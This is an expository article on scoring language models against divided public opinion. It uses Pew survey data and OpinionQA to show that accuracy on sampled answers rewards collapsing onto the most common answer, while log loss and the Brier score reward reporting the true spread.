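# Scoring a model against divided opinion: why accuracy rewards the most common answer and proper scoring rules reward the true spread

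## Questions on which people disagree, and what a model's answer is compared with

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text. Researchers often evaluate one by comparing its answers with people's answers. This is straightforward when a question has a correct answer, but people disagree about questions such as how much a government should spend on schools or whether a remark on women's clothing is sexist. For such questions, an evaluator must first decide what the model should match, such as the most common human answer or the whole spread of answers, including minority views. A model that always gives the most common answer does as well as any model can when the evaluator counts matches with that answer, but does poorly when the evaluator compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers.

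In December 2018 an American polling organization asked 2,524 adults to imagine that they were deciding what the federal government should do to improve life for future generations. What priority would they give to increasing spending for education? Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, prints the share that chose each answer:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
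| A top priority | 53.8% |
| An important, but not a top priority | 34.0% |
| A lower priority | 8.2% |
| Should not be done | 3.9% |

The pollsters' own tabulation, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 41 December 2018 Final Topline* (2019), lists 54, 33, 8 and 5 percent, with less than half a percent giving no answer. The two sets of figures differ by about a percentage point, and the difference doesn't affect anything below.

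Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* explains where such percentages come from. The pollsters keep a standing panel of randomly recruited adults who fill in questionnaires online, and they supply a tablet to anyone without internet access at home. For this survey they invited 3,397 panel members, of whom 2,524 responded. They deliberately sampled some groups more heavily than others, inviting every member who does not use the internet but only 4% of those outside the groups that the panel underrepresents. A plain count would therefore count some people's answers too heavily. To correct for this, the pollsters weight each respondent, first to undo the uneven sampling and then to match the sample to benchmarks for the whole population. The resulting percentages are still estimates, with a sampling error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. The response rate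 is 5.3% if one also counts the people who turned down the panel or dropped out of it.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 surveys of this panel, from 2017 to 2021, into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions for testing language models. (Jo counts 1,506.) Because the surveys include each respondent's answers, survey weight and demographic details, the percentage choosing each answer can be calculated for American adults as a whole and for each of 60 groups within them. The wording stays close to the original. The main change was to make every question stand on its own, since the pollsters had asked some questions, such as the one about education spending, as items in a list. Santurkar and colleagues also exclude refusals from the percentages and compare them separately. This hardly affects the education question,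 but in the same survey 8% would not say whether the American economy would be stronger or weaker in thirty years, and excluding them raises "stronger" from 38% to 41% and "weaker" from 54% to 59%.

The *population distribution*, written p, is the share of a stated population that chooses each answer option. The population must be stated because the same question can have a different p for each group. In Pew Research Center's *Worries, priorities and potential problem-solvers* (2019), 66% of Democrats called more spending on education a top priority, compared with 36% of Republicans.

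### What the model has to match

The smallest target is one respondent's answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with Asian public opinion, writes each answer as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. An answer that education spending is a top priority becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The weighted average of these rows over all respondents is the full histogram p. That is, p_i = Σ_h w_h · x_hi, where w_h is respondent h's weight, the weights add up to 1, and x_hi is 1 if respondent h chose option i and 0 otherwise.

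Keeping only the histogram's tallest bar gives the *majority label*, or mode, which is the option that the most people chose. Despite its name, it doesn't need to be the choice of more than half. When the same pollsters asked what would happen to the average family's standard of living over thirty years, 44% expected it to get worse, 35% expected no change and 20% expected it to get better, so the majority label is "get worse".

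The histogram doesn't record who gave which answer, and the majority label also omits the size of the minority. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, describe this loss in a dataset of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each of which three native speakers of the dialect judged for sexism. A comment that two of the three call sexist gets the same majority label as one that all three call sexist, and a model that gives the third person's answer counts as wrong. If the target is the distribution instead, the probability of "sexist" is two-thirds for the first comment and 1 for the second.

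The majority label can also be fragile. In the 2018 survey, about half the respondents were asked who would mostly pay for the long-term care of older Americans. Of these, 36% said older people themselves, 35% said family members and 28% said the government. If one respondent in a hundred switched from "older people themselves" to "family members", the label would flip but the histogram would barely change. With few respondents, there may be no majority label at all. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that predict human disagreement. In one of its examples, four people rated how similar in meaning two questions about aliens were, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5.

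That competition had one task for predicting the full distribution of labels and another for predicting a particular person's answer, given their identity. Opinion surveys seldom call for predictions about a known individual, so below, "one respondent's answer" means the answer of a person drawn at random from the population.

### What an evaluator can read off a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To pose a survey question, an evaluator lists the options under the letters A, B, C and D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks at the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, which they prompted to answer as a Democrat. They asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The natural logarithms of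 the probabilities for A ("a great deal") to D ("not at all") were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Converting these back to probabilities gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers very close to zero. Dividing each by their sum, so that they add up to 1, gives about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

An evaluator can use these numbers in three ways:

- **Top answer.** Take the most probable option, here A. A user gets this answer every time if the model runs with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token.
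- **Sampled answer.** Let the model draw at random according to its probabilities, so that it answers A about 55 times in a hundred and B about 45 times. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw.
- **Full probabilities.** Keep the whole set, (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0) after rounding.

The *report*, written q, is the set of probabilities, one for each option, that the evaluator reads off the model and scores. A single answer can be written as a report with probability 1 on that answer and 0 on the other options.

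Instead of taking q from token probabilities, the evaluator can ask the model to state percentages in words, or have it produce many answers and count them. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these methods by telling a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asking it to simulate the coin. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt, while stated percentages and a written-out sequence of 30 flips came much closer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) used questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and found that the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability 37% of the time, averaged over three models.

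This is partly because the prompts set different tasks, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model repeatedly answers as an individual participant, and the evaluator tallies the answers. In estimation, the evaluator asks the model what percentage of the population would choose each option. A person who can estimate an election result well still has only one vote, so it is not strange that a model's two distributions differ. The phrase "the model's distribution" is therefore incomplete without an account of how the evaluator obtained it.

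### A score pairs a target with a reading

To score a model, an evaluator picks one target and one reading, and then a rule that turns the two into a number. Every combination is possible, though some are more common than others:

| | Majority label | One respondent's answer | Full histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top answer** | modal-answer accuracy | respondent agreement | distance between p and a report with everything on one option |
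| **Sampled answer** | chance that a draw hits the majority label | chance that a draw matches a random respondent | distance between p and a tally of many draws |
| **Full probabilities** | log loss on the majority label | log loss, Brier score | total variation distance and other distances |

Modal-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's single answer matches the most common human answer. Respondent agreement is the chance that the model's answer matches that of a randomly drawn respondent. Log loss and the Brier score penalize a model for putting too little probability on the answer a person gives. A distance measures how much two sets of percentages differ. Later sections define each of these exactly.

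The same output can belong in several cells. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tried eight methods of getting multiple-choice answers from models simulating particular survey respondents. They compared the model's most probable option with each individual's answer. For subpopulations, such as women or the residents of one state, they averaged the simulated members' probabilities and measured the distance to the real percentages. Making the model name a single option generally matched individuals best, while asking it for percentages matched subpopulations best.

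### Expected score and optimal report

Suppose a question has n options and the evaluator compares a report q with the answer of one randomly drawn respondent. Write S(q, i) for the score when that respondent turns out to have chosen option i. Since this happens with probability p_i, the *expected score* is

S(q; p) = p_1 · S(q, 1) + p_2 · S(q, 2) + … + p_n · S(q, n).

In words, it is the average score the report would earn over a very large number of respondents. Take respondent agreement, which gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. If 30% of people choose the second option, a model that always names the second option has an expected agreement of 0.30. When the target is the majority label or the histogram itself, there is no respondent to draw. The score then depends on p directly, and the only averaging left is over the questions in the test. (If the histogram comes from a handful of people,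 chance comes back in through the estimate of p, which causes trouble of its own for distances.)

The *optimal report* for a given p is the q with the best expected score. Most of the scores here are losses, so the best is the lowest; for accuracy and agreement it is the highest. This definition assumes that whoever chooses q already knows p, so it describes which report a score favors, not whether any actual model knows enough about a population to produce it. When a model scores badly, it can be hard to tell whether it was wrong about what people think or was right but tends to answer in a way the score penalizes.

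One small example will serve for all the scores. A population faces a question with three options and splits

p = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15).

Out of every hundred people, 55 choose the first option, 30 the second and 15 the third. This is close to the education question with its two least popular answers merged, which would give 0.54, 0.34 and 0.12. Four reports compete:

| Report | First option | Second option | Third option |
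|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly all on the first option | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The true spread, p itself | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The report with 0.98 on the first option represents *opinion collapse*, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one option although the population is divided. It is almost the same as the report above it, but it gives each minority answer a 1% chance instead of none, which makes a very large difference to some scores. Someone who knew nothing about the population would give the uniform report. All the other reports have the majority label as their top answer. The question for each score is which of these four reports scores best, and whether some other report could beat it.

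## Accuracy: why always giving the most common answer scores best

Suppose a model answers a question by drawing an option at random from its report q, and an evaluator compares the result with the answer of a randomly drawn person. The model draws option k with probability q_k, and the person chose it with probability p_k. The two draws are independent, so both land on k with probability p_k · q_k. Adding this up over the options gives the respondent agreement:

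A(q; p) = p_1 · q_1 + p_2 · q_2 + … + p_n · q_n.

This is a weighted average of the population's shares, with the model's probabilities as the weights. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so agreement can't exceed the share of the most popular option. It reaches that share only if the model puts all its probability on that option, or on several options that tie for most popular.

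The result holds because the formula is linear in q. Each unit of probability on option k adds p_k to expected accuracy, no matter how much is already there. In the running example, where p = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), moving 0.10 of probability from the third option to the first adds 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.15) = 0.04. This gain never shrinks, so expected accuracy keeps rising until no probability is left on the minority options.

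For a sampled answer, the four reports earn:

| Report | Agreement with a random respondent | Chance of hitting the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 0.550 | 1.00 |
| Nearly all on the first option | 0.544 | 0.98 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| The true spread | 0.415 | 0.55 |

A model that samples its answers from the true spread scores 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415 on average. Against the majority label, it falls even further behind a model that always gives the most common answer, because only its draws of the first option count. It gets 55% of such questions "right", even though it knows the population's opinions exactly.

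Psychologists call this way of answering *probability matching*, and it is known to lower accuracy. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of two buttons, one that wins on 70% of trials and one that wins on the other 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while pressing it on 70% of trials and the other on the rest wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. When the researchers paid people for correct predictions over 240 trials, they started by choosing the better option about 70% of the time and then moved toward always choosing it, faster with three options than with two. Guinea baboons given matched tasks for food showed no probability matching. One explanation for the human result is that people look for patterns in random sequences.

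With two options and a majority share of m, matching the split of opinion instead of always giving the majority answer lowers expected accuracy by (1 − m)(2m − 1). This loss is zero when the population is unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 0.125 when the split is 75 to 25. For a gambler, who only wants to win, matching is a mistake. A model that samples its answers in proportion to opinion loses the same amount of accuracy, even if its answers were meant to represent the population.

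### Top answers and sampled answers

So far the evaluator has used a sampled answer. If the evaluator uses the model's most probable option instead, the penalty for spread disappears. The reports (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) all give the first option the highest probability, so all three have a respondent agreement of 0.55 and a modal-answer accuracy of 1. Accuracy therefore pushes models toward opinion collapse only when the answer is sampled, because a collapsed report then scores higher than an honest one.

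Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how closely their probabilities match the spread of opinion. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) used 6,902 recordings of acted Italian speech, each with five listeners' judgments of the emotion. They trained some classifiers on the most common of the five votes and others on the vote shares. Accuracy, measured against the most common vote with every emotion weighted equally, was 0.731 for the first group and 0.736 for the second. But the classifiers trained on vote shares gave probabilities much closer to the listeners' votes. The sum of squared gaps between the two was 0.162, compared with 0.236 for the classifiers trained on the most common vote, and a distance based on log loss was 0.510, compared with 1.223.

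Evaluators can also get a top answer by sampling several answers and taking a vote, which picks the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the result of this vote converges to the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows. In the running example, a model that reports the true spread gives the majority label with probability 0.55 on a single draw, about 0.62 with a vote over three draws (breaking ties at random), and nearly 1 with a vote over a hundred. Two evaluators could score the same model at 55% and nearly 100% on the same kind of question only because one of them took a vote.

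The difference can also vanish because the model hardly varies its answers. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six language models to pick one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, although following the stated probabilities would have produced about 166. With a random-number tool, each of the three models picked it 168 to 179 times. People tend toward probability matching in such tasks, unlike these models without the tool. A model that treats opinion questions this way loses almost no accuracy when its answers are sampled, but a tally of those answers makes a divided population look unanimous.

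### Proper, but not strictly proper

A scoring rule assigns a number to a reported distribution once an answer is observed. It is *proper* if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Whether accuracy is proper depends on how the evaluator reads the model's answer.

Scoring only a model's top answer amounts to using the *zero-one score*, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines for any number of options. A report scores 1 if the observed answer is its most probable option and 0 otherwise. If several options tie for most probable and one of them is observed, the report scores 1 divided by the number of tied options, so the uniform report over three options always scores 1/3. A model that reports the true p has an expected score equal to the largest p_k.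 No report can do better, so the zero-one score is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because every other report with the same top option does equally well.

Checking a sampled answer against the observed one gives a noisy version of the *linear score*, which is the probability that the report gave to the observed answer. Its expected value is p_1 · q_1 + … + p_n · q_n, the same formula as respondent agreement. In the running example, the true distribution scores 0.415 and a collapsed report scores 0.55, so the linear score is *improper*. Gneiting and Raftery warn that it has intuitive appeal but encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the most likely outcomes. They show the same problem with continuous quantities, where a forecaster whose belief is a bell curve can expect a higher linear score by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around its peak.

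Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the two scores are closely related. Their first example is a yes/no event. Write q for the reported probability of "yes" and p for the true one. As a loss, the linear score is 1 − q if the answer is "yes" and q if it is "no". (The absolute error, the gap between q and an outcome coded as 1 or 0, gives the same numbers here.) The expected loss is

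p · (1 − q) + (1 − p) · q = p + q · (1 − 2p).

The loss is lowest at q = 1 when p is above one half, because the factor (1 − 2p) is then negative, and at q = 0 when p is below one half. Someone who thinks "yes" has a 55% chance therefore minimizes their expected loss by reporting 100%.

*Properization* removes this reason to exaggerate. Before scoring a report, the evaluator replaces it with the report that would be optimal if the original were true. Someone who reports 55% then gets the score for 100%, and has nothing to gain by saying 100%. After the replacement, the loss is 0 if the side reported as more likely occurs and 1 if it does not, which is the zero-one score written as a loss. The linear score also becomes the zero-one score when there are more than two options, because its optimal report always puts all the probability on the most popular one.

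For the general proof, let q* be the optimal report when the truth is q, and let the new score of q be the old score of q*. A forecaster who reports the truth p gets the old score of p*, which by definition has the best expected value of any report. So no other report can beat the truth under the new score. The construction works only if an optimal report exists, as one always does for the linear score with a finite list of options.

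An evaluator who scores the model's top answer therefore ignores the rest of its spread, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating the most common answer's share. If the evaluator samples an answer instead, the model has to exaggerate that share to score best. Brehmer and Gneiting argue partly against blog posts that call classification accuracy improper, a label that is correct when the answer is sampled but wrong when the top answer is scored. They still think accuracy has serious limitations. The example shows why, since (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) is an optimal report but so is nearly any exaggeration of it. Only a strictly proper score, such as log loss or the Brier score, rules out the exaggerations.

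### What the majority label discards

Accuracy against the majority label also ignores the size of the minority and counts its answer as wrong. If the same annotators are often in the minority, their views go missing overall. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares each annotator's labels with the majority label on the items that annotator judged. For some tasks, such as recognizing joy, the majority label agreed with most annotators about equally often. In most cases, though, it under-represented or ignored the views of a substantial number of them.

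When opinion is almost evenly split, the majority label is unreliable even with a large panel. If a population splits 51 to 49 on a yes/no question, a random panel of five people produces the wrong majority label 48% of the time. A panel of 101 gets it wrong about 42% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about 26% of the time. On such a question, a model's accuracy depends largely on who happened to be on the panel.

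Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured this kind of instability. They took test items that ask whether a statement follows from a short text, chose those where only three of five annotators had backed the official label, and collected 100 new judgments for each. The majority label changed for 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from another. One item says that a woman on a bench is wearing headphones and asks whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said that this follows, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that it might or might not be true. Another item, about a person gliding under a parachute, split 50 to 50. The researchers deliberately chose contested items, and the changed labels make up only 4% and 5% of the full datasets. But the models they tested were nearly perfect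 where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they did not, so the contested items account for most of the models' errors.

The changes also follow a pattern. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) repeats the exercise for statements about pictures, with five new judgments per item. A majority chose neutral for 23% of the items originally labelled "follows" and 15% of those originally labelled "contradicts". Items seldom switched between "follows" and "contradicts".

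Ties are the extreme case, and Giordano and colleagues had to break them by choosing whichever of the tied emotions came first in their list. Classifiers trained on the most common vote reached an accuracy of 0.923 on recordings where all five listeners agreed, but only 0.484 on ties. A classifier that gives equal probability to both winning emotions describes the listeners correctly, but can still count as wrong because the other emotion came first in the list.

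Whether this matters for comparing models depends on how much people disagree. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) ranked AI systems by human judgments, then repeated the ranking with random subsets of the judges. On a set of chatbot answers where judges were unanimous 17% of the time, majority voting gave the least stable rankings of the three methods tested. On a set of abusive conversations where judges were unanimous 78% of the time, all three methods gave the same ranking every time, though there were only two systems to rank.

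Even a stable label can also favor the wrong model. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial language models as stand-ins for human raters judging whether comments were toxic. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable may have to pick one, and people and models may choose differently. When the researchers selected the model that agreed best with a single aggregated label, it performed up to 34% worse than the model they selected using methods that allow for several reasonable answers.

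### The ceiling on agreement

Comparing models with individual respondents avoids the majority label, but it makes a perfect score impossible. On each question, agreement can't exceed the largest share, so over a test of N questions the ceiling is the average of those largest shares:

ceiling = (1/N) · Σ max_k p_k, summing over the questions.

On three questions from the 2018 survey, the most common answers had 54% (education spending), 44% (the average family's standard of living) and 36% (who will pay for long-term care), an average of 45%. Even a model that knew American opinion perfectly would agree with a random respondent at most 45% of the time on these questions, and uniform guessing would achieve 31%. A score of 43% is therefore close to the best possible. On questions where 95% of people agree, a score of 80% is well below what a model could achieve by always giving the most common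 answer. As Gneiting and Raftery note, scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, since some outcomes are easier to predict than others.

The ceiling can rise if the model is given information about the respondent. Suppose half the population splits 80 to 20 on a question and the other half splits 30 to 70. The overall split is 55 to 45, so the ceiling is 0.55. If the model is also given which half each person belongs to, it can choose that half's more common answer, and the ceiling rises to (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75. Estimates of the ceiling based on only a few people tend to be too high. With five respondents and two options, for example, the larger observed share is at least 60% even if the population is evenly split.

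Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, call accuracy on individuals "uninterpretable" without a simple predictor to compare it with. They gave four language models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked for each person's answers. On an American survey, the best model was right 58.9% of the time. A lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics matched it, and a simple statistical model reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the best language model got 27.7% and the lookup table 38.8%. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy ceiling on each survey is at least as high as the best baseline score, though these baselines don't establish its exact value.

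### When accuracy is the right score

Accuracy has the advantage of being easy to understand. Most readers will understand "the model named the most common answer on 72 of 100 questions", whereas a log loss of 0.97 needs explaining. The top answer also depends less on how the evaluator gets it. Adjusting the temperature changes a model's probabilities but not their order, so the top answer stays the same.

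Accuracy also often changes little when the prompt changes. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a single answer on the American survey, its accuracy was 0.587, and when they asked for percentages and took the largest, it was 0.583. The same change reduced the distance between the model's distribution and the human one from 0.090 to 0.011, on a scale where 0 means identical. On the World Values Survey, however, it raised the model's accuracy from 0.170 to 0.269. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's finding that a model's stated favorite often differs from its likeliest token also suggests that accuracy can depend on how the model is asked.

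Accuracy is easiest to justify when a decision calls for exactly one answer and every wrong answer is equally bad. Naming the most common option then minimizes the expected loss, and no information about the minority would change the choice. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains in terms of decision theory that the mode is the best choice under a loss of 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. The paper criticizes that loss for whole texts, where a version that differs by one harmless word would count as completely wrong.

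Survey answers can raise a milder form of the same problem. "A top priority" is closer to "an important, but not a top priority" than to "should not be done". If the penalty for an error grows with the number of steps between the predicted and actual answers, the best single answer is the median, which may not be the mode.

One error can be worse than another even with only two options. Suppose 30% of people find a comment sexist, and a moderator considers it four times as bad to leave up a comment that a reader finds sexist as to remove one that the reader finds harmless. Leaving the comment up has an expected loss of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 per reader, while removing it has an expected loss of 0.70 × 1 = 0.7. The moderator should remove it, although the majority label is "not sexist". This calculation requires the 30% figure, and a model can have perfect accuracy even if its estimate of that figure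 is far off.

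## Log loss and Brier score: why only the true spread scores best

In 1950, American weather forecasters could get a better grade under many grading systems by forecasting something other than what they expected, a practice known as "hedging" or "playing the system". A model graded on sampled answers has a similar problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed that forecasters state a probability for each kind of weather, and that graders add up the squared differences between these probabilities and what happened. Forecasters who can't tell one day from another then do best by stating how often each kind of weather occurs, instead of always naming the most frequent kind. Similarly, a model does best by reporting how often people give each answer.

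For a survey question, write x_k = 1 for the option that a respondent chose and x_k = 0 for every other option. If the respondent chose option i, the *Brier score* of a report q is

B(q, i) = Σ_k (q_k − x_k)² = 1 − 2q_i + Σ_k q_k².

The Brier score ranges from 0, when the report gave the chosen option probability 1, to 2, when it gave another option probability 1. In the running example, the report (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) has a loss of 0.315 when a respondent chooses the first option, 0.815 for the second and 1.115 for the third. Lindgren (2026) points out in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that for yes/no questions many people count only the gap for "yes", which halves the score. Published Brier scores for such questions can therefore differ by a factor of two because of convention alone.

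*Log loss* uses only the probability that the report gave to the chosen option:

L(q, i) = −ln q_i.

The same report has a log loss of 0.598, 1.204 or 1.897 nats, depending on which option the respondent chose. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605, and a probability of 0 gives an infinite loss. An average log loss of 0.975 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the report gave to the observed answers is e^(−0.975), or about 0.38.

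The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of a proper score back at least that far. They credit Winkler and Murphy (1968) with the word "proper". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept.

### Proof that both rules are strictly proper

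Averaging the Brier score over respondents, of whom a share p_i choose option i, gives 1 − 2 Σ p_k q_k + Σ q_k². Adding and subtracting Σ p_k² turns this into

expected Brier score = (1 − Σ p_k²) + Σ (p_k − q_k)².

The first part doesn't depend on the report. The second is the squared distance between the report and the population distribution, which is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

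The expected log loss, −Σ p_k ln q_k, also splits in two:

expected log loss = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

The first part is the *entropy* of p, a measure of how spread out the population's answers are. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written KL(p‖q). To show that it can't be negative, use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Over the options that at least some people choose,

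−KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k / p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − 1 ≤ 0.

The first inequality is an equality only if q_k = p_k for every one of these options. So log loss is strictly proper too.

Under log loss, adding a little probability to option k lowers the expected loss at a rate of p_k / q_k, which falls as q_k grows. At the uniform report in the running example, the three rates are 1.65, 0.90 and 0.45, so moving probability from the third option to the first lowers the expected loss. At the true spread, all three rates are 1, so moving probability between options no longer lowers it. Under the Brier score, the corresponding rate is 2(p_k − q_k), which is zero for every option at the true spread. Expected accuracy is linear in q, so it has no such optimum in the middle.

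The four reports now score as follows:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Above the minimum | Expected log loss | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true spread | 0.585 | 0 | 0.975 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.082 | 1.099 | 0.124 |
| Nearly all on the first option | 0.874 | 0.289 | 2.083 | 1.109 |
| All on the first option | 0.900 | 0.315 | infinite | infinite |

The uniform report had the lowest accuracy of the four when the evaluator sampled the answer, but here it beats both reports that concentrate on the majority label. Putting all the probability on the most popular option, which has share m, gives an expected Brier score of 2(1 − m), while the uniform report over n options always scores 1 − 1/n. The majority-only report is therefore better only if m is greater than (1 + 1/n)/2, which is 75% for two options and 67% for three. Below that share, reporting the majority label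 with certainty does worse than reporting equal probabilities, which requires no knowledge of the population.

Reporting too much spread also worsens the score. The reports (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) miss the first option's share by 15 percentage points in opposite directions, the first exaggerating the majority and the second understating it. Both have an expected Brier score 0.035 above the minimum, and their expected log losses are 0.050 and 0.052 above the minimum for log loss. A model therefore can't keep improving its score just by making its answers more varied.

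### Two ways to lose the result

The proofs assume that the evaluator compares the model's full probabilities with the answers of individual respondents. If the evaluator reduces either the probabilities or the answers to a single option, the model again scores best by giving the most common answer.

Suppose first that the evaluator scores the probabilities against the majority label instead of individual answers. The observed answer is then always the first option, so the "true" distribution becomes (1, 0, 0). Against this label, the true spread of answers has a log loss of 0.598, the nearly collapsed report has 0.020, and the report that puts all its probability on the first option has 0. Log loss is still strictly proper, but it now rewards matching the label's distribution, which has no spread.

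Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps individual answers but samples a single answer from the model and treats it as if the model had given it probability 1. The Brier score is then 0 for a match and 2 for a miss, so the average score is twice the error rate. A model that samples from the true spread has an expected score of 1.17, which is worse than the 0.90 for a model that always gives the most common answer. A score reported as a Brier score therefore doesn't necessarily reward the true spread.

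### The minimum is not zero

Even a perfect report of the running example has a Brier score of 0.585 and a log loss of 0.975. These minimum scores, or floors, are above zero because people disagree. The Brier floor, 1 − Σ p_k², is the probability that two randomly drawn respondents choose different options, which is 58.5% here. Both floors are zero if everyone agrees and highest if opinion is evenly split. With three options, an even split gives a floor of 0.667 for the Brier score and 1.099 for log loss.

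The *score divergence* is the extra expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p, which a better report could avoid. It equals the squared distance between p and q for the Brier score and KL(p‖q) for log loss. On a yes/no question where 95% of people agree, the lowest possible expected Brier score is 0.095, so a model that scores 0.30 has an avoidable loss of 0.205. A model that scores 0.60 on the running example has twice the total loss, but only 0.015 of it is avoidable because the lowest possible score there is 0.585.

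The floor also depends on the information the model has. Brier gives an example of ten forecasts on occasions when it rained three times. The best constant forecast, a 30% chance of rain, would score 0.42. A constant forecast of 20% would score 0.44, and always forecasting "no rain" with certainty would score 0.60. The actual forecaster scored 0.19, well below the floor for constant forecasts, by giving higher chances of rain on the wet occasions than on the dry ones.

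Information about respondents lowers the floor in the same way. In the earlier example, one half of the population splits 80 to 20 and the other 30 to 70. A model that isn't given each respondent's half has a Brier floor of 0.495. With that information, it can report each half's own split, and the floor falls to 0.37, the average of 0.32 and 0.42, because some of the overall disagreement was a difference between the two halves.

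An evaluator doesn't need to know p to compare two models. If both models answer the same questions and are scored against the same respondents, the floor is the same for both and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average score from the other. Lindgren shows that an average of proper scores is also proper, even if every question has a different true distribution, and recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each observation. This makes it easy to estimate the uncertainty in the overall difference. But to measure how far a single model is from the best possible score, the evaluator has to estimate the floor, which requires enough respondents to estimate p well.

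A *skill score*, a common way to adjust for difficulty, divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Because the denominator depends on which outcomes occurred, forecasters can gain by reporting probabilities that differ from their beliefs. For the Brier score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

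### Rare answers

Both rules have the same optimal report, but they can rank two wrong reports differently. In the running example, suppose a model reports (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), which is roughly right about the two most popular options but nearly leaves out the third, which 15% of people choose. Its expected Brier score is 0.615, better than the uniform report's 0.667, but its expected log loss is 1.254, worse than the uniform report's 1.099. More than half of that log loss comes from the 15% who chose the third option. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such reversals between proper scores are unavoidable and persist even with unlimited data. An evaluator who expects every model to be somewhat wrong must therefore decide which errors matter more.

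The two scores differ most when a share is very small. Suppose 1% of people answer "yes" to a question and a model reports 0.01%. Its Brier score is about 0.0002 above the floor, the same as if it had reported 51% when the true share was 50%. Its log loss is 0.036 above the floor, about 180 times the excess for the 51% report. The Brier score depends on the absolute gap between the reported and true shares, while log loss is sensitive to their ratio, which here is 100 to 1.

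This sensitivity is useful if a model's report should never omit a small minority's answer, because log loss heavily penalizes leaving it out. But a few respondents who misread a question or clicked at random can also dominate the average score. With the Brier score, each respondent adds at most 2 to the total, so odd answers have less effect. The Brier score also barely penalizes a model for confusing an opinion that 1% of people hold with one that nobody holds.

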